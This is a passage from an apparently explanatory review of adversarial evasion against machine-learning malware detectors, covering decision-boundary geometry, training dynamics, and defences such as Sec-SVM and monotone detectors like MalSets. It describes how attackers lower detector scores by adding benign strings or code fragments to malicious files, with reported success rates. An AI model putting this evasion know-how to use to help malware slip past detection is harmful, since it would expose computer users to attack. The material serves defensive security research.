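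The objection does hold for regions that no permitted edit can reach. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a worked example in which the best classifier against an adversary can take any value outside the adversary's reach, because those values do not affect the adversarial risk.

### Whether the boundary encloses malware or benign files

Another objection is that an unconstrained score need not be negative. Biggio and colleagues accept this and illustrate it with two detectors, each with two features. They attack both by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a sample in the direction that lowers $g$ fastest.

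An adversary who moves a sample into a region without training data cannot be confident of evading the detector, because the result depends on which class the decision boundary encloses. If the boundary encloses the malicious samples, everything outside it counts as benign, and an attack succeeds by moving far enough from known malware. If it encloses the benign samples, an attack can reach a region far from all the data where the score barely changes, and stop there while the sample is still classified as malicious.

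For the kernel in the example, the sign of $b$ determines which of these cases applies. Far from every training sample, all the kernel terms approach zero, so $g(x)$ approaches $b$. The region with positive scores is therefore bounded if $b$ is negative and unbounded if $b$ is positive, as *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) proves in general. Both signs occur in ordinary use because $b$ depends on the training data.

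They wanted to keep the positive region bounded. In one of their examples, investigators want to know whether a photograph came from a suspect's camera, and a photograph unlike any in the training set should not produce a match. They therefore modified the training so that $b$ is negative. In a malware detector, the positive class is malware, so enclosing the benign files requires a positive $b$.

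Raising the threshold has the same effect as lowering $b$ by the same amount, so the choice of threshold can reverse the outcome. If an operator raises the threshold by 0.2 to reduce false positives, the detector with $b=+0.1$ behaves like the one with $b=-0.1$, and the file with a count of 8 passes. For kernel scores of this type, a higher threshold makes the detector more likely to label regions without training samples as benign.

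A linear score has a flat boundary that encloses neither class, so the regions it labels benign and malicious both extend indefinitely. Gori and Scarselli (1998) found in *Are multilayer perceptrons adequate for pattern recognition and verification?* that a neural network with one hidden layer needs more hidden units than inputs to have a closed boundary. Even with enough units, the boundary may be open, and they proved that determining whether it is open is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. A defender therefore cannot assume that such a network's boundary encloses the benign files, and checking may be difficult.

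### Enclosing the benign class

Biggio and colleagues propose designing detectors to draw a tight boundary around the benign files and label everything else malicious. An adversary would then have to imitate benign files, which may be impossible in some cases because a malicious PDF must still contain a working exploit. One way to get a tight boundary is to add a term to the training loss that penalises the detector for labelling regions with low $p(x)$ as benign.

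They expect this to raise the false positive rate. A region where $p(x)$ is truly near zero contains almost no benign files to flag, but the designer doesn't know $p$ and has to estimate from a finite sample where benign files occur. Some regions that look empty contain benign software that the sample missed. Each such program may be rare, but together they can make up a noticeable share of files. If 0.5% of benign files fell outside the boundary, the false positive rate would already be five times the 0.1% maximum that Nguyen and colleagues set for products in use. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a later review of attacks on machine learning, shows the same trade-off, with a tighter boundary blocking more attacks but misclassifying more legitimate samples.

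A one-class detector trained only on benign files learns a boundary that encloses them, but it does not use what is known about malware. In *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015) tried to do both. They combined an ordinary two-class detector with two one-class detectors, one for benign and one for malicious samples. A final one-class detector, trained on the scores that these three gave to benign samples, made the decision.

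They tested the system on spam and on 2,000 PDF files. They measured the detection rate averaged over false positive rates below 1%. Without an attack, the combined system did about as well as the two-class detector on spam and slightly worse on PDFs, while the one-class detectors did very badly on spam. As the simulated adversary changed more words or added more keywords, the combined system's detection rate fell more slowly than the two-class detector's.

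Later work extended the design to other data. *Improving the security of Image Manipulation Detection through One-and-a-half-class Multiple Classification* (2019) uses it to detect edited images, and attributes one-class detectors' lower accuracy when not under attack to training without examples of the other class. In *Employing Deep Ensemble Learning for Improving the Security of Computer Networks*, a neural-network version of the design cut one attack's success rate on network data from 99% to zero. This is limited evidence of security, because a detector that resists one attack can fail against a better-suited one, as the PAD-SMA detector did.

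Researchers still build malware detectors from benign files alone. In *Enhanced Consistency Bi-directional GAN (CBiGAN) for Malware Anomaly Detection*, Wijayasiri, Fok and Thing (2025) convert each program into an image and train a network to reconstruct images of benign programs. They treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of malware. They trained on 3,798 benign programs, then repeated the training with 15,000 to cover more kinds of benign software. Their main measure summarises performance across all false positive rates, so it is a poor guide to performance at the very low rates that products need. Their test set had 1,266 benign programs, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean misclassifying about one of them.

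Enclosure also has no effect on modified malware samples whose vectors match those of benign files. *Wild Patterns* reports an example from robot vision, where a classifier rejected images whose features were far from the training data. This stopped attacks that changed the image slightly, but larger changes made the features indistinguishable from those of the class the attacker was imitating, and the classifier accepted the images.

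## How the training algorithm sets the boundary away from the data

For files unlike those in the training set, a detector's score depends on the weights the training algorithm starts from, the steps it takes and when it stops. Implicit bias is an algorithm's tendency to reach one solution among the many that fit the training data. Researchers became interested in it because neural networks often have more weights than training samples, and training tends to find weight settings that do well on new data even though most settings that fit the training data would do badly (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*).

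Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. The algorithm starts from small random weights and repeatedly changes each one in the direction that lowers the empirical risk, by an amount proportional to the slope of the risk with respect to that weight.

### A feature that no training file contains

Take a linear score and a feature $j$ that is 0 in every training file. With $\ell'$ for the slope of the loss with respect to the score, the slope of the empirical risk in the feature's weight is

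$$\frac{\partial \hat{R}_D}{\partial w_j} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell'\big(y_i, g(x_i)\big)\, x_{ij} = 0$$

Every term contains $x_{ij}$, which is zero. Gradient descent therefore never changes $w_j$, and the weight keeps its random initial value.

One such weight barely changes the score, but an adversary can add many of these features at once. Suppose 10,000 features never occur in training, and their initial weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. About 5,000 of the weights are negative, with an average of −0.008. Adding all 5,000 of those features to a malicious file lowers its score by about 40. Adding 5,000 features at random would typically shift the score by only about 0.7 in either direction, because positive and negative weights mostly cancel. Adding only the 100 features with the most negative weights lowers the score by about 2.7,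 and adding only the top 25 lowers it by about 0.8.

Starting training from zero weights and using weight decay are two common ways to remove the effect. With zero starting weights, an unseen feature's weight stays at zero. Weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, penalises large weights. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight that the data never affect moves towards zero. A support vector machine includes such a penalty, and its best solution gives an unseen feature a weight of exactly zero, since any other value would add to the penalty without reducing the loss. Drebin is a support vector machine, so leftover random weights cannot explain why it missed every malicious app in the Android benchmark at a budget of 100. The features that lowered its scores must have occurred in its training set.

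The effect also needs a feature list that designers fixed in advance, since a list built from the training files contains no unseen strings.

Rare features are a more realistic concern. If a string occurs in only one of 75,000 training apps, only one term of the sum above is non-zero. With the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y\,g(x)})$, the slope is then at most 1/75,000, so a thousand steps with a step size of 0.1 move the weight by at most 0.0013, about an eighth of the standard deviation of its initial value. Some training methods take larger steps for such weights, so they change faster.

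New combinations of familiar features raise the same problem. Suppose strings A and B always occur together in training. The loss then depends only on the sum of their weights, so weights of 3 for A and −3 for B fit the data as well as 0 for both. But a file that contains only B scores 3 lower with the first pair of weights. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so their difference stays at its initial value.

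If a direction $v$ in feature space is perpendicular to every training vector, gradient descent leaves the part of $w$ along $v$ unchanged. There are many such directions when the feature list is large. The 75,000 training apps of the Android benchmark span at most 75,000 dimensions, so a detector that kept all 1,461,078 strings would have at least 1,386,078 independent directions perpendicular to every training app. Many of these directions don't correspond to any edit of a real app.

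### Neural networks trained on data in a subspace

The same reasoning applies to a neural network's first layer. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked out the consequences for a network with $m$ hidden units:

$$g(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k \max(0,\; v_k \cdot x)$$

A unit of this kind, called a ReLU, is active when its input is positive. An active unit outputs its input, and an inactive one outputs zero. Training starts from random $v_k$ whose coordinates have variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of features, and adjusts them by gradient descent on the logistic loss. The output weights $w_k$ stay fixed at $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$. The theorems require all the data to lie in a linear subspace with $d - r$ dimensions, so the data never vary in the other $r$ directions. They place no conditions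 on the number of training samples or their arrangement within the subspace.

Each training step adds a combination of training vectors to $v_k$. Those vectors all lie in the subspace, so the part of $v_k$ perpendicular to it stays random. At a data point where $a$ of the $m$ units are active, the slope of $g$ perpendicular to the subspace is the weighted sum of $a$ such random parts. Its squared length is about $ar/(md)$, and with probability at least $1 - e^{-r/16}$ it satisfies

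$$\lVert \nabla_{\perp}\, g(x) \rVert \ge \sqrt{\frac{a\,r}{2\,m\,d}}$$

If half the units are active and the data leave half the directions empty, the slope is at least 0.35. By comparison, the average slope is 0.02 between two files that have scores of +1 and −1 and lie 100 apart in a space of 10,000 features. The score can therefore change much faster in an empty direction than between the two classes.

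A steep slope at one point does not guarantee that the score crosses zero, because units switch on and off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore constructed a perturbation $z$ that does cross. For a file with a positive score, $z$ adds up the random perpendicular parts of all the $v_k$ with negative output weights and subtracts those with positive ones. Random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so moving along $z$ affects each unit mainly through its own part. It raises the inputs of units that lower the score and does not raise the inputs of units that increase it. The score changes sign within a distance of

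$$\lVert z \rVert \le 8\sqrt{2}\; g(x)\; \frac{m}{a_-}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{r}}$$

where $a_-$ counts the active units with negative output weights. The direction of $z$ is the same for every file with a positive score, and only the necessary distance varies.

Suppose a network has 100 hidden units and 140,000 features, the data leave 70,000 directions empty, and a file activates 25 units with negative output weights. If the file's score is 1, a perturbation of length 64 is enough to change its classification, with probability about 98.7%. By comparison, a vector of 140,000 coordinates, each about 1 in size, has a length of about 374. The proof needs many empty directions (at least about 67,000 for a network of this size), which Melamed and colleagues describe as a limitation of their technique.

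They also proved that smaller initial weights or L2 regularisation reduce the perpendicular slope. The slope is proportional to the standard deviation of the initial weights, and regularisation multiplies it by $(1 - \eta\lambda)^T$ after $T$ steps, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\eta = \lambda = 0.01$, about 37% of the slope remains after 10,000 steps and 0.005% after 100,000.

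Experiments tested this on a three-layer network, using synthetic points and images of handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights in the first layer increased the distance to the boundary for attacks that could leave the data subspace, but made almost no difference for attacks that had to stay inside it.

Applying these theorems to malware takes some care. The perturbation $z$ increases some features and decreases others, all by fractional amounts, whereas an additive modification of binary features can only change them from 0 to 1. The theorems also require directions in which the data never vary, but real data vary a little in many directions.

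### Features that vary only a little

A string that occurs in one app in 10,000 has a variance of about 0.0001, compared with 0.25 for a string that occurs in half of all apps. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) showed how a linear classifier can be changed to depend heavily on low-variance features and still classify almost all the data the same way.

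Suppose the data are normally distributed around the boundary, with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. A classifier that uses mainly the first direction has a boundary almost perpendicular to it. If the boundary is tilted so that the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the first direction grows from 9° to 81°, the classifier assigns only 0.2% of the data to a different class, because hardly any lie far enough out in the second direction. But a typical data point is now more than six times closer to the boundary, and the shortest path across it runs mostly along the second direction, in which the data hardly vary.

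This makes tilted solutions possible, but training doesn't necessarily find them. To see when it does, Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, using seven strengths of regularisation. They measured the angle between each weight vector and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. The angle was about 5% of a right angle with the strongest regularisation and 92% with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. At the three weakest settings, training error approached zero and test error rose, because the classifier used low-variance directions to fit peculiarities of individual training images.

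The weight vectors never tilted along directions in which the images did not vary at all, which is consistent with a support vector machine giving zero weight to an unseen feature. The tilting comes from overfitting a finite sample, and suitable regularisation prevented it.

Regularisation worked less well when Tanay and Griffin first rescaled every pixel to the same variance. The weight vector still turned by 95% of a right angle at the regularisation strength that gave the best test accuracy. Changing pixels at the edge of the image, away from the digit, could then change the predicted class. Rescaling would have a similar effect on a rare string. If the string occurs in one app in 10,000, adding it changes its feature by 100 once the feature has been divided by its standard deviation.

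A classifier can also fail because it gives low-variance features too little weight. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) uses birds and insects as an example. Wing length varies a lot and separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. Having a beak separates the two groups completely but varies much less than wing length. The most robust classifier would use both features. Gradient descent soon learns to use wing length, because the loss is highly sensitive to the weight on that feature. This sensitivity also limits the step size, so the weight on having a beak grows slowly.

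Haldar and colleagues proved that, for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, the number of training steps needed in the low-variance direction grows with the ratio of the high variance to the low one. If that held for app strings, the weight of a string found in one app in 10,000 would need about 2,500 times as many steps as the weight of a string found in half of them. The training loss may be close to zero before then.

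In their experiments, image classifiers kept becoming harder to attack long after test accuracy had levelled off. On images of ten kinds of object, 4,000 passes through the training data brought accuracy under attack to about 60%, whereas earlier work had reported 0% for ordinary training. These figures may be misleading because they come from a single gradient-based attack. Prolonged training can make the loss so flat that the gradient gives such an attack no usable direction, even when adversarial perturbations exist. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, did not become harder to attack.

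### What very long training converges to

If a linear score can separate the training classes perfectly, the weights never converge under gradient descent on the logistic loss, because larger weights always reduce the loss a little further. As Vardi explains, the direction of the weight vector still approaches the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training sample.

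The largest-margin solution gives no weight to features that never occur in the training set. Random initial weights on these features eventually stop mattering because they stay the same size while the other weights grow, but this growth is extremely slow. Once a training file has a score of $s$ on the correct side, each further step raises it by roughly $e^{-s}$, so reaching a score of $s$ takes on the order of $e^s$ steps. Reaching a score of 40, to match what the 10,000 unseen features could subtract, would take about $10^{17}$ steps.

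Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved that convergence can be just as slow in a non-linear network, even a tiny one. Their training set has two points, −1 with a negative label and +1 with a positive label. The network has two ReLU units:

$$g(x) = \max(0,\, w_1x + b_1) - \max(0,\, w_2x + b_2)$$

The best boundary is at 0, which gives a margin of 1. Once each unit responds to only one of the two points, the boundary lies at

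$$x^* = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2}$$

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the initial weights, and the denominator grows like $\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. The boundary approaches 0, but for almost all initial weights that classify both points correctly, the shortfall in the margin shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$.

For example, if $w_1 = 2.5$, $w_2 = -0.5$ and both $b$s are zero at the start, the boundary begins at 0, the best possible place. Early training moves it away because the two units learn at different speeds. With a step size of 0.05, it is still about 0.08 from the centre after a million steps, and about 0.04 after a trillion. A margin of 0.92 instead of 1 is a small loss that would not by itself make a classifier fragile. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, since the same dynamics can arise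 in part of such a network, but they proved the result only for two units.

Reaching the limit would not necessarily help, because training maximises a different kind of margin in many non-linear networks. It favours the smallest weights that give every training sample a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and small weights do not guarantee a large distance between the samples and the boundary.

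Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, studied two-layer ReLU networks trained on clustered data. Each cluster has a single label, and the cluster centres lie far apart in nearly perpendicular directions. The paper proves that some network of this kind withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$, comparable to the distance between clusters. But gradient descent with vanishingly small steps converges to networks that classify new samples well and fail under much smaller perturbations. Adding hidden units does not change the result. The data vary in every direction, so the vulnerability does not come from initial weights that training left unchanged.

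A different type of unit can reverse the outcome. Smorodinsky and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Hancheng Min and René Vidal, who also studied shallow networks trained on clustered data but replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version of it. In that setting, gradient descent with vanishingly small steps finds networks with guaranteed robustness. The effect of implicit bias on robustness therefore depends on the architecture as well as the data.

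Haldar and colleagues object that the perturbations studied by Frei and colleagues are large enough for a person to notice in an image. The objection matters less for malware, because a large change to a file can leave its true label unchanged.

### How much of the input space a class takes up

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the whole region that a network assigns to a class. They adjusted images of random noise until the network gave a chosen class, such as "cat", a probability above 0.9, and then estimated how many dimensions the resulting images spread over.

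The first measure of dimension, the participation ratio, is $(\sum_j \lambda_j)^2 / \sum_j \lambda_j^2$, where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances of the images along their principal directions. It equals 3 if the images vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others. The second, the nearest-neighbour estimate, compares each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and it gives only a lower bound for the networks. The images have 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel.

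| Images measured | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images a standard network assigns to one class | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Images the most robust networks assign to one class | about 250 | at least 150 |

By the first measure, a standard network's "cat" region extends in almost every direction of the input space, and most of the images in it look like noise. Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples, because a region that fills nearly all of the space passes close to every image, including images of dogs. In a simplified model where the region is an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to 3,072.

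Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more accurate under attack. How the images were collected may contribute to this correlation. The search stops as soon as the network is confident, so for a fragile network the images stay close to their random starting points, which already vary in all 3,072 dimensions. A high participation ratio, the measure of dimension, therefore partly reflects how little the starting noise had to change.

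The measurement has no direct counterpart for malware. A two-class detector must label every vector, so at least one of its classes extends in every direction. Evasion is easier if that class is the benign one, as it was for the kernel detector with a negative $b$.

### Adversarial examples that stay close to real data

Many of these explanations assume that an adversarial perturbation moves an input off the data manifold, the low-dimensional set near which real data lie. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) tested this assumption and found that it holds for ordinary attacks, but that adversarial examples also exist on the manifold.

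To know exactly where the manifold was, they generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and changes of size and slant. An ordinary attack, which could change any pixel slightly, moved images off the manifold almost at a right angle. They then restricted the attack to changing the settings that generate the letters, so every result was a letter that could have occurred in the data. These attacks were harder to find but still succeeded.

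Stutz and colleagues regard on-manifold examples as ordinary test errors that an attacker has searched for. As they trained on more images, up to 40,000, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack both fell, but the success rate of the ordinary attack barely changed. They found similar patterns in photographs and in images of handwriting and clothing, where they had to estimate the manifold.

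This result limits what off-manifold directions can explain. A detector that scored every point off the manifold correctly could still miss malicious files that resemble ones already in circulation. Salvatore and colleagues accept this and say their explanation allows for adversarial examples both on and off the manifold.

### Evidence from code

Most of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from theory, synthetic data or images. In *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, Melamed and Caruana (2023) applied the theory to a detector of malicious scripts in PowerShell, a language that administrators use to manage Windows computers. They wanted to identify which words in a script led the detector to flag it.

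A standard method ranks words by how steeply the score changes with each one. This ranking will be misleading if many of the steepest slopes come from leftover initial weights. Melamed and Caruana proved that two networks of the kind described above, trained on the same data from different random weights, have nearly unrelated slopes off the data subspace. Slopes that reflect the data should be more alike across networks, so Melamed and Caruana trained extra copies of the detector from different starting weights, discarded words with very steep slopes, and ranked the rest by how well the copies agreed.

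For one malicious script, the standard ranking selected routine network settings at the beginning. The new ranking selected commands that download, decode and run content, which are much closer to what makes the script malicious. This suggests that leftover initial weights affect a real malware detector's slopes, but does not show how often modified scripts would evade the detector.

The finding also bears on attacks that use a surrogate classifier, which an adversary trains to approximate a detector they cannot inspect. An attack that relied only on the surrogate's leftover random weights should fail against a detector trained from different ones. Attacks often carry over from one model to another, so they must also exploit something the models learned from similar data. For example, the perturbations that Frei and colleagues constructed depend only on the data distribution, and the same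 perturbation works against separately trained networks.

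## Why added benign content can outweigh malicious evidence

All the strings that made Drebin classify malicious apps as benign in the Android benchmark had occurred in its training data. A linear detector such as Drebin learns a negative weight for a string if, with all other strings held equal, its presence suggests that an app is benign. An adversary can therefore lower a malicious app's score by adding such strings, without removing any of the malicious evidence. This kind of evasion can work even in regions of feature space that the training data covers.

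### Evidence in a linear score

In a linear score, the slope with respect to a feature is the feature's weight:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_j} = w_j$$

The slope doesn't depend on $x$, so the features that lower the score most are the same for every file. An adversary who knows the weights can use one ranked list of features against all malware, skipping only those a file already contains. With a kernel score or a neural network, the slopes vary from file to file, and the best additions may vary too.

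Suppose a malicious file scores 1.5 and lacks four features with weights of −0.9, −0.5, −0.3 and −0.1. Adding them in that order lowers the score to 0.6, then 0.1, then −0.2, so three additions are enough to evade the detector. If the same total of −1.8 were spread evenly over nine features, each would have a weight of −0.2. Seven additions would then leave the score at 0.1, and the eighth would lower it to −0.1. If no feature has a negative weight, adding features cannot evade the detector.

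In general, let $a_1 \ge a_2 \ge \dots$ be the sizes of the negative weights on features that the file lacks. The adversary needs the smallest $k$ for which

$$a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_k > g(x)$$

Spreading the weights evenly increases the number of additions needed to evade a detector, but it doesn't change the total negative weight available. Both detectors in the example have 1.8 of negative weight, so a file that scores 1.5 can evade either one if enough additions are allowed, but a file that scores 2 can't.

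### Limiting the largest weight

Demontis and colleagues used this reasoning in 2017 to design Sec-SVM, the hardened version of Drebin. If an adversary changes $K$ binary features, and $|w_{(1)}|, |w_{(2)}|, \dots$ are the sizes of the weights in descending order, the average fall in score per change has an upper limit:

$$\frac{g(x) - g(x')}{K} \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |w_{(k)}| \le \max_j |w_j|$$

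Sec-SVM minimises the same quantity as Drebin's support vector machine but also keeps every weight between a lower and an upper bound. The usual penalty on large weights is not enough. Demontis and colleagues cite a proof by Xu and colleagues that this penalty is equivalent to training against noise that changes every feature slightly. Defending against an adversary who completely changes a few features requires a limit on the largest weight instead.

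They tested the idea on 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. In each of ten repetitions, they trained on 30,000 randomly chosen apps and kept the 10,000 strings whose frequencies differed most between the two classes. For comparison, they averaged the weights of 50 support vector machines trained on random subsets of the apps and strings, an older way to even out the weights.

On unmodified malware, the averaged detector caught more than 96% at a false positive rate of 1%, and the other two caught slightly less. Demontis and colleagues then simulated an adversary who knew all the weights. Changing two features per app reduced the ordinary detector's detection rate to 60%, while Sec-SVM's rate fell that far only after fifteen were changed. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary detector, 1 in the averaged one and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

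Some of the ordinary detector's most exploitable weights were based on very few malicious apps. Two of the strings that the simulated attack added most often each occur in about 0.05% of malware. A training set of 30,000 apps contained roughly 1,300 malicious ones, so each string appeared, on average, in fewer than one of them. The data could show that such a string is more common in benign apps, but they provided little basis for estimating how large its negative weight should be. Bounding the weights limits the damage from such estimates.

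The drawback is that the detector depends on thousands of strings, many of them redundant. A detector that uses only a few strings is easier to explain and takes less storage, but an adversary has to offset fewer features to evade it.

### Sums inside a neural network

A neural network can combine evidence in more complicated ways than a linear score, but it often starts by adding evidence up. Herzog and colleagues showed this for multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. When the features are zeros and ones, the input to a first-layer unit $k$ is

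$$v_k \cdot x = \sum_{s \in S} v_{k,s}$$

where $S$ is the set of listed strings that the app contains. The network in effect looks up a column of numbers for each string and adds the columns together, which Herzog and colleagues call sum pooling. They rearranged a trained network called DeepDrebin into this form, and its results did not change at all.

Added benign strings can offset malicious evidence in a sum by lowering the output of a unit that raises the score, or by raising the output of a unit that lowers it. Suppose a network has two units, A and B, which output zero when their input is negative, and the score is A's output minus B's. A malicious string adds 2 to A's input and nothing to B's, while each benign string subtracts 0.5 from A's input and adds 0.3 to B's. The last column of the table replaces each sum with the largest single contribution.

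| Benign strings added | Output of A | Output of B | Score with sums | Score with maximums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 3.0 | −3.0 | 1.7 |

In unit A, negative contributions offset the malicious string's contribution of 2. In unit B, many small contributions add up to a large one. Herzog and colleagues measured both effects in DeepDrebin. On average, units that tend to raise the malware score were active in 28% of apps before an attack and 13% after it. For units that tend to lower the score, the average rose from 18% to 29%.

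### Keeping only the strongest evidence

Max pooling replaces the sum with a maximum. If $\phi_j(s)$ is the contribution of string $s$ to unit $j$, the pooled value is $r_j(S) = \max_{s \in S} \phi_j(s)$. When an adversary adds a set of strings $T$,

$$r_j(S \cup T) = \max\big(r_j(S),\, r_j(T)\big) \ge r_j(S)$$

Added content cannot lower a pooled value, so it cannot cancel evidence already there. Small contributions also don't add up, because ten strings that contribute 0.3 each still give a maximum of 0.3. But an attacker can still evade detection if a high pooled value can lower the score. In the two-unit example, a single string that contributes 2.5 to B brings the score down to −0.5.

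The remaining step is to constrain the head, the part of the network that turns pooled values into a score. With a linear head that has no negative weights,

$$g(S) = \sum_j w_j\, r_j(S) + b, \qquad w_j \ge 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g(S \cup T) \ge g(S)$$

This is a monotone detector, and the guarantee holds however many strings an adversary adds, even one who knows every weight. Herzog and colleagues built one called MalSets. It uses a general-purpose text encoder from OpenAI to turn each of an app's strings into 3,072 numbers, which a small network reduces to 200. MalSets then takes the maximum of each of the 200 numbers over all the strings and applies the linear head to the results. Because the encoder accepts any text, MalSets can use strings that first appear after training.

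Monotone detectors are older than this design. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) removed negative weights from existing detectors by setting them to zero after each training step. In a linear detector with binary features, the constant $b$ must then be negative, or every file would count as malware. This constant determines how much malicious evidence a file needs before the detector flags it. Benign features still help set $b$ during training, but they cannot lower an individual file's score.

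In a multilayer perceptron, the constraint has to cover every layer. Herzog and colleagues first constrained only DeepDrebin's last layer, and their strongest attack evaded the classifier every time, because evidence could still cancel out in the earlier layers. When they constrained all the layers, every attack failed.

### Results on apps from 2021 to 2024

Herzog and colleagues compared these designs on the 224,965 Android apps in the extended Hypercube collection, about a tenth of which are malicious. Every month after the initial training, they gave each detector the correct labels for the 400 new apps it was least certain about, as if an analyst had examined them.

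The twelve existing detectors were two linear models, four ensembles of decision trees and six neural networks. Five simulated attackers added as many as 100 fragments of benign code to each malicious app that a detector had caught. The table gives the share of those apps that were then misclassified as benign for each attacker, averaged over the detectors that are not monotone.

| Attacker | How it chose fragments | Average success |
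|---|---|---|
| Blind random | At random, with no knowledge of the features | 62.3% |
| Informed random | At random among fragments that add a feature the detector uses | 82.8% |
| AdvDroidZero | By a search guided by the detector's scores | 61.3% |
| EvadeDroid | At random, keeping a fragment only if the score fell | 89.5% |
| White-box | The fragment that lowered the score most, using full knowledge of the model | 96.4% |

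Even the blind attacker succeeded in more than half of its attempts. This is consistent with the experiment in which random bytes produced no evasions, because code from benign apps, unlike random bytes, contains strings that the detectors associate with benign software. Adding enough of this code can lower the score without any careful selection.

The next table shows the F1 scores of several detectors. DRMD is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and RAMDA is a neural network designed to be robust to adversarially modified samples. MonoGBT is an ensemble of decision trees with a monotone score.

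| Detector | F1, no attack | F1, white-box attack | Detected malware that evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling, unconstrained head | 0.481 | 0.023 | 96.5% |
| DRMD | 0.436 | 0.000 | 100% |
| MalSets | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0% |
| Random forest | 0.383 | 0.000 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin | 0.375 | 0.000 | 100% |
| RAMDA | 0.363 | 0.152 | 64.4% |
| Drebin | 0.305 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.269 | 0.000 | 100% |
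| MonoGBT | 0.239 | 0.239 | 0% |
| Drebin, no negative weights | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0% |
| DeepDrebin, no negative weights | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0% |

Sec-SVM's even weights gave it no protection from an attacker who could add up to 100 code fragments. The random forest failed as completely as the linear detectors, although its trees split on one string at a time instead of summing weights. Max pooling with an unconstrained head did little better. Summation therefore makes evasion easier, but even without it, additions can succeed whenever the presence of a benign feature can lower the score.

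Herzog and colleagues calculated each fragment's effect on the features in advance and did not rebuild the apps, so some evasions in the table might fail with real files. This does not affect the zeros for monotone detectors, because the guarantee covers every possible addition. A more important gap is that the F1 scores are not at the same false positive rate, so the ranking could be different at the 0.1% that products need.

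### The cost of ignoring benign evidence

Without an attack, a monotone detector usually misses more malware than an unconstrained one. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, measured this gap on more than a million Windows programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. They trained ensembles of decision trees on scans from before each of five dates and tested them on later scans. The unconstrained detector caught 74.6% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.9%, and the monotone one caught 61.9% at 1.0%.

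Incer and colleagues call this drop of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. They made the score monotone and also discarded about half of the 200,000 features because an adversary could easily change those in either direction. The experiment does not show how much each change contributed to the drop.

Some of a monotone detector's errors are unavoidable for a given set of features. Suppose a benign app contains every string that a malicious app contains, and some others. The detector must give the benign app at least as high a score, so it can't catch the malicious app at any threshold without also flagging the benign one. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of malware when detectors use a list of 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 strings, and 3% when they use every string.

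MalSets is their attempt to reduce the loss in F1 score by using every string and pooling the evidence better. It still loses about 20% of the F1 score of its unconstrained version, not much less than the 23% that Drebin loses without negative weights. The tree ensemble loses 37% and DeepDrebin 65%. Without an attack, the constrained MalSets still has a higher F1 score than ten of the twelve existing detectors, partly because its unconstrained version is the best detector in the comparison.

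The text encoder may not be essential, because a monotone detector with max pooling and a fixed list of 100,000 strings reached an F1 score of 0.405, slightly above MalSets. However, its confidence less reliably indicated which of its labels were wrong.

Running both kinds of detector also limits the loss in detection. Incer and colleagues flagged a program if either a monotone or an ordinary detector flagged it, and set both thresholds higher to keep the combined false positive rate near 1%. The pair caught about 73% of malware, almost as much as the ordinary detector alone. The monotone detector caught 56%, and the adversary could not hide those programs with any of the modifications the study considered easy. Only the ordinary detector caught the other 17%, so those programs lacked this protection.

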